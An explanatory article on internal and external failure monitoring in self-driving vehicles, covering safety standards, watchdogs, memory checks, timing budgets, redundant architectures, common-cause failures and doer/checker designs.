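# Internal and external failure monitoring in self-driving vehicles, and how each can lead to accidents

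## What a self-driving vehicle must watch: its own condition and the road

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck driven by computers. Engineers call the equipment that drives it an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary for the field, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, even if only on certain roads or in certain weather.

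An automated driving system (ADS) has to monitor both the vehicle and the road while it drives. Internal monitoring checks whether the vehicle's own parts and software are working as designed, because computers crash, sensors slip out of alignment and brakes wear. External monitoring checks whether the vehicle is correctly interpreting the road around it, including traffic, weather and unexpected events, and whether it is still in conditions its designers planned for. Either kind of monitor can miss a real problem or report one that does not exist, and both mistakes can lead to a crash.

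### The driving loop

Automated driving repeats a loop many times a second. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of a seminar of researchers and engineers, describes the loop's general pattern as "sense-understand-decide-act". The loop can be divided more finely into six steps: sensing, localization, perception, prediction, planning and actuation. Problems inside or outside the vehicle can disrupt any of these steps.

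In sensing, cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A loose connector inside the vehicle can cut off a camera, and dense fog outside can scatter the laser pulses before they reach the car ahead. In localization, the software estimates the vehicle's position, usually by matching sensor data against a stored map and combining this with satellite positioning and wheel rotation data. A motion sensor whose calibration has drifted can shift the estimated position sideways, as can tall buildings along a street that reflect the satellite signals.

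Perception turns the raw measurements into a list of cars, pedestrians, cones and other objects, each with a position and a speed. An overheated processor may deliver that list late. A person in a bulky carnival costume may look unlike anything in the software's training data. Prediction then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. If a faulty clock puts the wrong times on two images, the software will compute the wrong speed for everything in them. A cyclist may also swerve round a pothole, which a forecast based on past motion would not predict.

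Planning picks a path and a speed. A software bug can keep the vehicle on an expired path. Planning can also go wrong when every computer is working, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light and the usual rule no longer applies. Finally, actuation uses motors and valves to turn the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. A steering motor can lose power, or a tyre can lose grip on ice.

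Errors in perception can cause errors in later decisions. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe perception functions that build an internal model of the surroundings and decision functions that rely on that model. A planner can therefore work correctly and still steer toward a pedestrian who is missing from the model. A monitor that checks only whether the planner is running will not detect this error.

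### What the driver used to notice

In an ordinary car, the driver does much of the monitoring. Drivers hear a grinding wheel bearing, feel the brake pedal go soft, clean a dirty windscreen and slow down when fog comes in. A driverless car faces the same problems, so its designers have to build in ways to detect them.

The level of automation determines how much of this work the software does. SAE International's scheme, as set out by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines Levels 0 to 5 by what the driver and the system each do. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver still watches the road, responds to events and takes over when something breaks. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a "fallback-ready user" must be able to step in. At Level 4 the system also handles its own breakdowns but drives only in limited conditions,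 a restriction that Level 5 removes.

The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and take over when needed. Which category a system belongs to depends on its design, not on how people use it. For example, SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. When a driver-assistance system misses a fault, a human is supposed to catch it, but a Level 4 vehicle has no one aboard with that responsibility.

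Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) start from that absence in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*. They argue that because engineers can never fully prevent external disturbances, internal degradations and failures, a Level 4 vehicle has to assess its own abilities as it drives and adapt its behaviour to them. This requires what they call self-perception, in which the vehicle generates knowledge about its internal state from measurements of itself and its surroundings. Measurements of the surroundings can reveal faults in the vehicle itself. For instance, every lane line looks tilted when an outward-facing camera has shifted on its mount.

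Zoox, a robotaxi developer, already has a "robot monitor" that tracks the overall health of a vehicle's hardware and software and helps coordinate redundant subsystems. Schubert and colleagues report comparable principles at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. They also found no public account of how any company decides what its vehicles should measure, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether those measurements are complete.

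On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. The regulation is based on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after deployment.

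### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines these terms for computer systems in general. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

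A frozen camera image shows how faults, errors and failures connect. Suppose a robotaxi's front camera sends thirty images a second to the main computer. The camera's software has a bug that makes it keep the last image instead of fetching new ones if two internal messages arrive in the wrong order. The bug is the fault, and it stays dormant for months while the messages arrive in the right order. One afternoon the order flips, and the camera's memory now holds an old image labelled as current, which is the error. When the camera sends that image to the main computer, the camera has failed, because its job is to deliver current images.

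The chain then repeats one level up. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known to engineers as ISO 26262, treats a component's failure as a fault in the system that contains it. For the driving software, the frozen image is a fault. It causes an error in the software's model of the street, which still shows a pedestrian on the kerb after the real pedestrian has stepped into the road. If the car drives on, the vehicle as a whole has failed. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the surroundings, and on an empty street the same frozen image harms nobody. ISO 26262 therefore counts a failure as a hazard only where outside circumstances would let it contribute to an accident.

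Many errors never cause a failure. The lidar may detect the pedestrian whom the camera missed, or a fresh image may replace the old one in time. Monitoring is meant to find errors before they cause failures. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent as long as no signal reveals it. A frozen image can stay latent for longer than a dead camera, which sends nothing and can therefore be detected with a simple timer. A frozen camera keeps sending well-formed images on schedule, so the monitor has to compare them with one another or with the car's motion. Even that comparison can mislead, because a healthy camera also sends nearly identical images when the car is stopped at a red light on an empty street.

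A fault can also make a part work less well without stopping it. Schubert and colleagues call this a degradation and keep the word failure for a lost function. For example, a camera that drops from thirty images a second to ten has degraded. The car may still be able to drive with it at a lower speed, but a monitor that reports only "working" or "broken" gives the planner no reason to slow down.

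### When nothing is broken

The frozen image is a malfunction, meaning that a part did something its designers did not intend. The ISO 26262 standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The cause can be a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out chip, or a systematic failure, such as a software bug that every copy of the program shares. The standard does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as built.

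A second standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers that subject. Its central term is functional insufficiency, which means that the design works as built but cannot cope with the situation. The insufficiency may be in the specification, as when it omits an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. Either kind causes harm only in particular circumstances, called the "triggering condition". In one of the standard's examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No part has broken, but the system's recognition is too inaccurate for that sign in that setting.

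Now suppose the robotaxi's camera works properly and delivers a sharp, current image of a pedestrian in a white coat against a snowbank, but the software does not recognize her. The car drives on, just as it did with the frozen image. A new camera would have fixed the frozen image, but it would not help the software recognize this pedestrian.

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, since a poor specification is a design mistake. Avižienis and colleagues do interpret them this way, using the term "specification fault" when a system meets its specification but its users still find the result unacceptable. ISO separates the two subjects because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, while ISO 21448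 deals with whether the intended function is safe. The distinction matters for monitoring because a check that compares a part with its specification can find a malfunction but not a gap in the specification.

Besides the vehicle's own sensors, ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by the driver. It also covers help from remote staff and messages from an operations centre where these can affect the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard. It excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers. ISO now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

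### Design limits, fallback and the stopped vehicle

An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. An ODD might consist of the mapped streets of one city, at speeds up to 70 km/h, in any weather except heavy snow. Under ISO 21448, the ODD also covers the state of the system, including its computing and sensing capabilities. A vehicle can therefore leave its ODD by losing a sensor, even on a clear day on a familiar street. Checking whether a vehicle is within its ODD requires both internal and external monitoring.

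ISO 21448 defines fallback as the response of the driver or the system to a failure, a detected functional insufficiency, or detected potentially hazardous behaviour. The driver or the system then either continues driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. In driver assistance, the driver always performs the fallback. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user does, and if that person does not respond, the vehicle may use what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 system must perform the fallback itself, and SAE International gives the demanding example of a complete loss of power.

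The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. ISO 21448 defines it only as a state that reduces risk, although the name suggests that the risk is as low as possible. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. A stopped car can still be in considerable danger if, for example, it is in the fast lane just past a bend rather than on a wide hard shoulder.

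The same difficulty arose in drafting the UN regulation. An amendment proposed in May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". A comment from the previous month, SAE's *ADS* (2026), addressed the duty to report vehicles that fail to reach this condition. SAE noted that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe stopping place, and did not define such a place. On that reading, a car that stops in a live lane would comply with the rule.

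### Where the cause lies

A failure is internal or external depending on where its cause lies, regardless of which sensor detects it or where the damage appears. Internal failures can originate anywhere in the vehicle, including the tyres and brakes, not only in the ADS. This is consistent with the definition reproduced in Standardland's *DDT performance-relevant system failure*, under which a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably can be in the driving system or in another vehicle system.

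A problem has an external cause if another vehicle of the same design, in perfect condition, would have the same problem in the same place at the same moment. Otherwise, the cause is internal. A vehicle in perfect condition is clean, well maintained, loaded with current data, and running software that does exactly what its designers specified.

Even when the experiment traces a failure to an external cause, the designer may still be responsible. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault can produce an error only if the system already has an internal weakness. Low sun, for example, blinds a camera because the camera's design can handle only a limited range of brightness.

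**Mud on a lens.** The second vehicle's lens is clean, so the cause is internal, even though the mud came from the road and no component has broken. The camera may pass every electrical self-test, with normal voltage, temperature and frame rate. Software that looks for this problem, such as the degradation detection in Tesla's driver assistance, has to examine the image itself.

**Sun glare** also affects the second vehicle, so the cause is external. It ends when the car turns a corner. However, a pitted windscreen in front of the camera can scatter the light and make the glare much worse, in which case there is an internal cause as well.

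A vehicle's map becomes outdated when the road changes and the map file is not updated. A second vehicle with a current map would not have this problem, so the cause is internal. ISO 21448 lists maps among the information that infrastructure provides, which would make them external, but it is more useful to treat a map that the vehicle stores and drives by as part of the vehicle, because the fix is a new map. An outdated file may be uncorrupted and pass a file check, so the error can be found only by comparing the map with the road.

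A self-driving vehicle can lose its data link because its modem has failed, which is an internal failure, or because the mobile network is down, which is an external one. Both look the same from inside the car, but information from other vehicles can distinguish them. If every car in the district has lost contact, the modem is unlikely to be the cause.

When a worn tyre slides on ice, the tyre is the cause if a new one would have gripped, and the ice is the cause if a new one would have slid too. On winter roads both often contribute, and the wheel sensors measure only slip, which doesn't identify the cause.

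The same symptom can come from an internal fault or from conditions on the road, and the right response depends on which it is. If the front camera delivers a blank white image because of fog, the vehicle can slow down or wait for the air to clear. If the camera's exposure control is stuck, waiting will not help. A vehicle may drive slowly for miles with impaired vision because it mistook the stuck control for fog, or stop unnecessarily in a traffic lane because it mistook fog for a broken camera. A second sensor can reveal a disagreement without showing which sensor is wrong, as when the radar reports a car and the camera reports none.

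Another difficulty with external monitoring is that the vehicle has no known correct value to check its view of the street against. An internal check can often compare a reading with such a value, such as the proper voltage of a circuit. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on a crossing. The vehicle cannot directly measure, while driving, the probability that its software has missed her. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as estimates of the perception software's uncertainty, or the times of day, weather and vehicle speeds associated with poor perception. These substitutes can look normal even when the software is wrong.

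Avižienis and colleagues note that a mechanism that detects failures can itself fail, either by giving a false alarm or by giving no signal when function is lost. Each of these errors can involve a cause inside or outside the vehicle, which gives four routes to an accident.

| | Missed detection | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | A fault in the vehicle goes unnoticed: TuSimple truck crash, Arizona, 2022 | A monitor reports a fault that does not exist: Pony.ai crash, California, 2021 |
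| **External** | The vehicle misreads the road and no check steps in: Uber crash, Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | The vehicle reacts to a danger that is not there, as when software takes a road sign for a car ahead |

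## How the vehicle checks its own hardware and software

Internal monitoring consists of many small checks, each suited to a particular kind of fault. One check detects a program that has stopped, another detects a corrupted number in memory, and another detects a steering motor that does not follow its commands. A vehicle needs a wide range of checks because each one misses some faults. The checks also have to detect a fault quickly enough for the car to respond before it leaves its lane.

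### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in hardware, that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. The software has to set the counter back to its starting value at regular intervals, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the software hangs, the counter runs down to zero and the computer restarts.

*Proper watchdog timer use* (Koopman, 2014) describes how designers misuse watchdog timers. A car's computer runs many tasks at once, and if only one of them kicks the watchdog, the others can stop without causing a reset. The lowest-priority task is a particularly bad choice, because it gets more time to run when a more important task stops. Koopman recommends that every task report when it finishes a cycle, and that the software kick the watchdog only when all of them have reported. The countdown also has to be short. If a task should run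 every 5 milliseconds (ms) and the designer sets the watchdog to 800 ms, the task can be 795 ms late before the watchdog resets the computer, and a car at 100 km/h travels 22 metres in that time.

A watchdog inside the chip it monitors can fail along with the chip. Analog Devices, which sells separate watchdogs, recommends using one for this reason in *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Part 4*. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* reports that ISO 26262 is also pushing designers toward separate watchdogs.

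Even a well-designed watchdog checks only that tasks finish. A planner that finishes on time in every cycle does not trigger it, even if the planned path goes through a wall. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), part of a software standard that many carmakers share, includes further checks. "Logical supervision" checks that program steps run in the right order, and "windowed" watchdogs also react to a reset signal, or "kick", that comes too early. These catch a program that has jumped to the wrong place, but not wrong arithmetic.

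Heartbeats do a similar job between computers. Each computer sends a short message at a fixed interval, and the receiver treats silence as a failure. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a component that can check any stream of messages this way. By default, it raises an error after one second of silence, according to Autoware Foundation's *topic state monitor*. A monitor that has failed can look the same as one with nothing to report, so an older version of Autoware also marked a diagnostic as stale after one second without a message, according to TIER IV's *autoware_error_monitor*. A congested network can cause a false alarm by delaying a healthy computer's heartbeat.

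### Memory and processors

Stray radiation and electrical noise can flip a single bit in a memory chip. If that bit represents 64, a stored distance of 5 metres becomes 69 metres. Error-correcting memory guards against this by storing check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the computer reads the data, its memory controller recalculates the check bits, identifies the flipped bit from the pattern of mismatches, and flips it back.

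With two flipped bits, the mismatches reveal an error but not its location, so the computer has to discard the data. Three or more flips can produce the same mismatches as a single flip elsewhere, so the computer may "correct" the wrong bit and add another error. The method also protects data only while it is in memory. If the processor calculates a wrong distance and stores it, the memory returns the same wrong distance.

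To detect calculation errors, two processor cores run the same instructions on the same data, and a circuit compares their outputs. This is called lockstep. Often one core runs a few clock cycles behind the other so that a voltage spike does not hit both at the same instruction. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so a lockstep pair can only stop or try again. A third core allows a majority vote. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) uses the general term M-out-of-N for a system that works as long as M of its N components do.

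Lockstep does not help with software bugs. Both cores run the same program, so they produce the same wrong answer and the comparison passes.

### Old, impossible and implausible data

A sensor reading can be correct but too old to use. If a vehicle is driving towards a parked car at 50 km/h, an image that is 200 ms old shows the car almost 3 metres farther away than it is. Senders therefore attach a timestamp, a running number and a checksum to each message. The receiver rejects messages that exceed an age limit and can use the running number to detect lost or repeated messages. The timestamp must record when the measurement was made. The frozen camera in the previous section labelled an old image as current, so an age limit would not catch the fault. If the camera's image chip numbered each exposure itself, the receiver could detect the fault from the repeated number.

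The same reasoning applies to the whole chain from sensor to steering command. TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, requires the total delay to stay within a deadline in every cycle. The deadline is the shortest that any situation in the ODD requires, and it does not change with the car's speed. This is cautious, but a delay that would be harmless at walking pace still triggers an alarm.

Range checks compare a reading with physical limits. A wheel speed of 900 km/h and a steering angle that jumps by 40 degrees in a hundredth of a second are both impossible. These checks need very little computation and work well against broken wires and short circuits, which tend to push a reading to one end of its scale, but they can't detect a wrong value within the normal range.

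Plausibility checks use other information to predict what a reading should be. Autoware's localization filter, as ROS Index documents it, predicts the car's position from its earlier position and motion. It then calculates how far each new measurement lies from the prediction, relative to the expected spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is simply

distance = |measured − predicted| ÷ standard deviation

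Suppose the filter predicts that the car is in the centre of the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a sensor puts it 0.5 metres to the left. The measurement is 5 standard deviations from the prediction, so a filter with a limit of 3 would ignore it. But if the sensor drifts by a centimetre at a time, it never exceeds the limit, and the filter follows it out of the lane. The filter can also reject correct measurements if its prediction is wrong, perhaps because the wheels have skidded.

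Many vehicles carry two or more sensors for the same quantity, such as the steering angle, and compare their readings. The designer has to decide how much disagreement to allow. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, an error of 1.5 degrees can go undetected, while a tolerance of 0.2 degrees may let ordinary noise trigger alarms. Sensors can also agree when they are all wrong. If two cameras share a bracket and it bends, both will point the wrong way and still agree.

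### Localization, power and actuators

A localization integrity check tests whether the vehicle knows its position accurately enough to drive. Localization software estimates its own uncertainty, which can be drawn as an ellipse around the car's estimated position. Autoware Foundation's *autoware_localization_error_monitor* multiplies this uncertainty by three. By default, it reports an error when the ellipse's longer radius exceeds 1.5 metres or its sideways extent exceeds 0.3 metres, and gives warnings at 1.2 and 0.25 metres. The sideways limit is stricter because a car 1.7 metres wide has only 0.9 metres on each side in a 3.5-metre lane.

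This check can miss errors because the ellipse is the software's own estimate. In a tunnel with identical wall panels, the software might match its laser scan to the wrong panel and place the car several metres from its true position, while still reporting a small ellipse. Autoware therefore has further localization diagnostics. Autoware Foundation's *autoware localization evaluation scripts* lists checks for a biased rotation sensor and an unstable position estimate, and a check of how well the laser scan matches the map.

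Power diagnostics measure the voltage and current of each supply. A weak battery can show a normal voltage until the steering motor draws a heavy current, so a useful test has to put the battery under load. Actuator diagnostics compare the computer's command with the measured response. If the computer commands 5 degrees of steering and the motor's angle sensor shows 1 degree, the steering may be faulty, or the wheel may only be pressing against a kerb.

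Backup parts are harder to check because the vehicle rarely uses them. A spare brake circuit can fail unnoticed months before it is needed. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a BMW prototype that checks for such failures at start-up. Each control unit runs diagnostics and signals that it is ready only if it finds no failure. Automated driving cannot begin until all the components have sent this signal. Because parts can also fail during a trip, the units also exchange signals while the vehicle is driving.

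### The timing rule

A check must find a fault early enough for the vehicle to respond. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the standard's definition, which is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Detection and reaction both have to fit inside it:

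detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time is the time between a fault and its discovery. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) defines reaction time as the time from that discovery until the system is in a controlled state.

Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift sideways at 1 metre per second when it is 0.9 metres from the lane line. The fault-tolerant time interval is then 0.9 seconds. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect the fault and the backup takes 0.4 seconds to stop the drift, the car moves 0.7 metres and stays in its lane. If detection takes 0.6 seconds, the total is 1.0 second and the car crosses the line, even though the monitor correctly detected the fault.

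A monitor that reacts to the first bad reading saves time but causes false alarms. If a sensor delivers 100 readings a second and random noise makes 1% of them bad, such a monitor would raise a false alarm about once a second. Waiting for three bad readings in a row would reduce this to about once in three hours, and waiting for five to about once in three years. Five readings take only about 50 ms. However, these figures assume that each bad reading is independent of the last, which isn't true when a loose connector produces a burst of them.

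In *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) calculated how long a steering system made by JTEKT, a Japanese supplier, has to detect a fault and restore steering. They assumed that the steering motor loses power in a curve, the wheels straighten by themselves, and the car runs straight on until it touches the outer lane line. From the time this takes, they subtracted half a second for the car to settle once steering returns.

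| Curve radius and speed | Time to leave lane, calculated | Time to leave lane, simulated | Time to restore steering, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m at 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 1.08 s | 0.49 s |
| 230 m at 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 1.06 s | 0.41 s |
| 88 m at 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 0.24 s |

The slowest car has the least time because its curve is much tighter. The calculated times are shorter than the simulated ones mainly because the calculation treats the wheels as straightening instantly, which makes it conservative. To meet the 240 ms limit, JTEKT's engineers kept a backup controller running in sync with the main one, and it took over within 10 ms. When they injected faults in a simulator and in a real car, the car's path did not change.

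These intervals rule out the 800 ms watchdog and the one-second heartbeat limit described earlier, because both would report the steering failure after the car had left the lane in the tightest curve. BMW's prototype, which has backups for both its main driving computers and its steering, allows 200 ms for switching to a backup. All such figures also involve some judgement. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* points out that engineers usually know exactly when a fault occurs but decide subjectively when the hazard begins. JTEKT's engineers put that moment at the lane line, but it would come sooner if a lorry were drifting over the line from the next lane.

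### Continuing with a failed part

When a driver-assistance computer detects its own fault, it can switch itself off and leave the driving to the human, which engineers call fail-silent behaviour. A Level 4 vehicle must be fail-operational, meaning it can keep driving after a failure for at least as long as it needs to stop safely. Schorn (2021) argues in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* that cars need to tolerate only single faults, because they can reach a safe state more quickly than aircraft can.

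The reliability targets are still demanding. Schorn gives a mean time to failure of a billion hours, while TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* suggests at most one failure in 100 million hours, or roughly ten thousand years. Designers try to reach these targets by combining several less reliable computers.

BMW's prototype has two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering. The normal channel drives while the fallback channel stands by. If a unit reports a failure or stops sending signals, the remaining units deactivate its channel and activate the other one. Only the normal channel can drive the motor, since a car that loses propulsion can still steer and brake. Schmid and colleagues checked the switching logic with a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for any that break the rules. They found failures that they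 say other analyses would have missed.

Triple modular redundancy uses three channels, each of which performs the whole driving task, and a voter that compares their outputs. If each channel has a probability p of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 3 in 100 million. Voting on driving decisions is harder than voting on numbers. The three channels run different software so that they don't share bugs, and two healthy channels may plan paths on opposite sides of an obstacle. The voter therefore checks whether outputs are similar rather than identical.

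*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a voter does in each case. If at least two outputs are similar, the voter passes one of them to the steering and brakes. If no two are similar, it sends no output, and the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance. If two channels have stopped sending output, the voter accepts the third channel's output, even though it has no other output to compare it with.

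In a doer/checker/fallback design, the doer is the main driving software, the checker examines each path the doer proposes, and the fallback continuously prepares a way to stop. A small selector normally passes on the doer's commands, but switches to the fallback when the checker rejects them. The three parts do not have to agree on the best way to drive, so this design avoids the problem a voter has when two good answers differ. However, it depends heavily on the checker, because the selector will pass on a dangerous path if the checker approves it.

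### Four architectures compared

Manufacturers disclose little about their designs. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* says that proprietary architectures are hard to compare and that their overall logic is often an afterthought. Drago and colleagues built mathematical models to compare four published designs for a Level 4 highway pilot, a system that drives itself on motorways.

The voting design is triple modular redundancy. The "channel-wise" design has one checker for both the doer and the fallback, while the "layer-wise" design has a separate checker for each. In the fourth design, AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits on how the doer may drive, such as a maximum speed in the current conditions, and hands control to a fallback if the doer exceeds them. Nothing checks AD-EYE's fallback. All four designs have two identical voters or selectors and use the stored stopping manoeuvre as a last resort.

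The models are stochastic activity networks, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place at random times. A token in the place "Channel 1" means that channel 1 works. When the channel fails, the token moves to a place for silent channels or to one for erratic channels, which send wrong commands. Rules determine whether the vehicle is still working, has stopped safely or has reached an unsafe state. The software calculates the probability of each outcome without simulating individual trips.

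Drago and colleagues assumed that every complex component, such as a driving channel or a checker, fails on average once in 100,000 hours. At that rate, a component has about a 5% chance of failing within 5,000 hours and a 30% chance within 35,000. They assumed that voters and selectors, which are simple enough for engineers to verify fully, fail once in a million hours and only by going silent. In the main scenario, 87.5% of complex-component failures are independent and the rest affect two or more components at once. A failed component behaves erratically 30% of the time, and the stored stopping manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time. For the voting design, they also tried three rates at which healthy channels disagree, from once in 10,000 hours to once in a million.

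The table ranks the designs from 1 (best) to 6. "Safety" is the probability of avoiding the unsafe state over 35,000 hours, and "reliability" is the probability of still operating.

| Design | Safety | Reliability | Likelihood of eventually ending in a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | 1 | 3 | Among the lowest |
| Channel-wise | 2 | 5 | Second highest |
| Voting, rare disagreement | 3 | 1–2 | Among the lowest |
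| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 | Highest |
| Voting, medium disagreement | 5 | 1–2 | Among the lowest |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 | Higher than the other voting designs |

The voting design ranks anywhere from near the top to the bottom, depending on how often its healthy channels disagree. Each disagreement triggers the stored stopping manoeuvre, which fails 15% of the time in the main scenario. Running different software on each channel protects against shared bugs, but if it makes the channels disagree once in 10,000 hours, the resulting loss of safety is greater than in any of the other designs.

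The other differences come mostly from what each design does after a first failure. The channel-wise design stops the car almost immediately, so it is safe but unreliable. The layer-wise design and the voting design with little disagreement can continue with fewer working parts, which leaves them exposed to a second failure. The layer-wise design can therefore be the safest over 35,000 hours and still be among the most likely to end in an unsafe failure if it runs indefinitely.

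This last result unrealistically assumes that nothing is repaired during 35,000 hours, or four years, of continuous driving. If an operator replaced a failed channel the same night, much of the exposure would be removed, and the designs that keep operating after a failure would probably look better. The model also leaves out the time it takes to detect a fault, so it cannot show whether any of the designs would meet the timing rule.

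Drago and colleagues varied their assumptions to see which ones mattered. The success rate of the stored manoeuvre most affected the channel-wise and AD-EYE designs, which rely on it most. More erratic failures made unsafe endings more likely in the layer-wise and voting designs. In AD-EYE, they also made the system run longer before failing, but a longer time to failure does not always mean a safer system. Part of the reason is that an erratic fault in the unchecked fallback can go unnoticed, and the car drives on without a working backup.

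The researchers call their results indicative because they have not compared them with data from real vehicles. Two of the five work at TTTech Auto, a supplier of vehicle safety software that argues for designs with a monitor in *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*. The researchers nevertheless found the voting design more reliable.

### When channels share a cause

Redundancy multiplies small probabilities, which is only valid if the failures are independent. Take two channels that each fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. By chance alone, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply. Joint failures then come about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times as often. If s is the shared fraction, the probability of a joint failure is roughly

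s × p + (1 − s)² × p²

The first term dominates unless s is tiny. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce independent joint failures by a factor of 100, but shared failures by only a factor of 10. Adding a third channel on the same power supply would not protect against a failure of that supply.

Drago and colleagues' main scenario has a much larger shared fraction, 12.5%. When they varied the independent share of failures from 80% to 95%, the ranking of the designs by time to failure stayed the same, and the proportion of safe and unsafe endings barely changed. The share made little difference because the model includes no repairs, so separate failures accumulate over tens of thousands of hours. But in a one-hour trip that starts with everything working, their rates imply a chance of about 1 in 800,000 that a shared failure strikes a three-channel system, compared with about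 2 in 10 billion that two of the channels fail separately.

Shared causes can be hard to find because they often lie outside the channels. Two computers from different makers may sit in the same compartment and overheat together, or take their time from the same clock. Two software teams may work from the same mistaken specification. Verifying the switching logic does not protect against these shared causes, and Schmid and colleagues' proof holds only if developers have already prevented dependent failures.

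Separate power supplies, wiring and computers remove many of these causes, but they also add parts that can fail. Julitz and colleagues note that systems built on a single computer are more reliable, although systems with several computers are better protected against failures with a common cause. A designer who counts only independent failures would therefore choose the single computer.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults, but performance limits are harder to address. Using different kinds of sensor reduces the overlap in these limits but doesn't eliminate it, since heavy rain, for example, weakens both cameras and lidar. *The Safety Shell* (2023) shows the effect of such overlap in seven simulated driving tests. In five of them, both channels of several two-channel designs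 had a perception weakness at the same time, and none of those designs detected the danger. The same designs kept the car safe in the other two.

Independence also affects how much testing a developer must do. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that a developer can set a lower target for each redundant channel and test the channels separately, which may take much less driving than testing the whole system. But the developer must first verify that the channels are independent or account for their dependence in the statistics. In the example above, a team that overlooked the 1% of shared failures would overestimate its system's safety a hundredfold.

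### Can a simple checker judge complex driving?

Doer/checker designs appeal to engineers because the doer is often a large neural network that nobody can fully verify. If a small, verifiable program can block the doer's dangerous outputs, the doer does not have to be perfect. But a program small enough to verify may contain too little information about driving to identify which outputs are dangerous.

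A checker might have a single rule, that the car must always be able to stop before the nearest object in its lane. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and firm braking, a car needs about 20 metres to stop. If the doer plans to steer safely around a double-parked van, the checker will reject the plan and brake once the van is less than 20 metres away. Engineers can loosen the rule to allow steering around obstacles, but the checker then has to detect whether the neighbouring lane is free and predict whether a cyclist in it is about to turn.

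*The Safety Shell* compares designs, including one that enforces safe distances with a fixed set of formulas. That design could not keep the car going in either of the two tests in which an object remained in front of the vehicle.

Supporters of checkers can reply that judging a path is easier than finding the best one, because a checker only has to use geometry to work out whether the proposed path would hit something. But it still needs its own perception to locate the obstacles, and perception is the part that engineers find hardest to verify. Drago and colleagues accept this in their model, where they treat only the voters and selectors as simple and give every checker the same failure rate as the doer.

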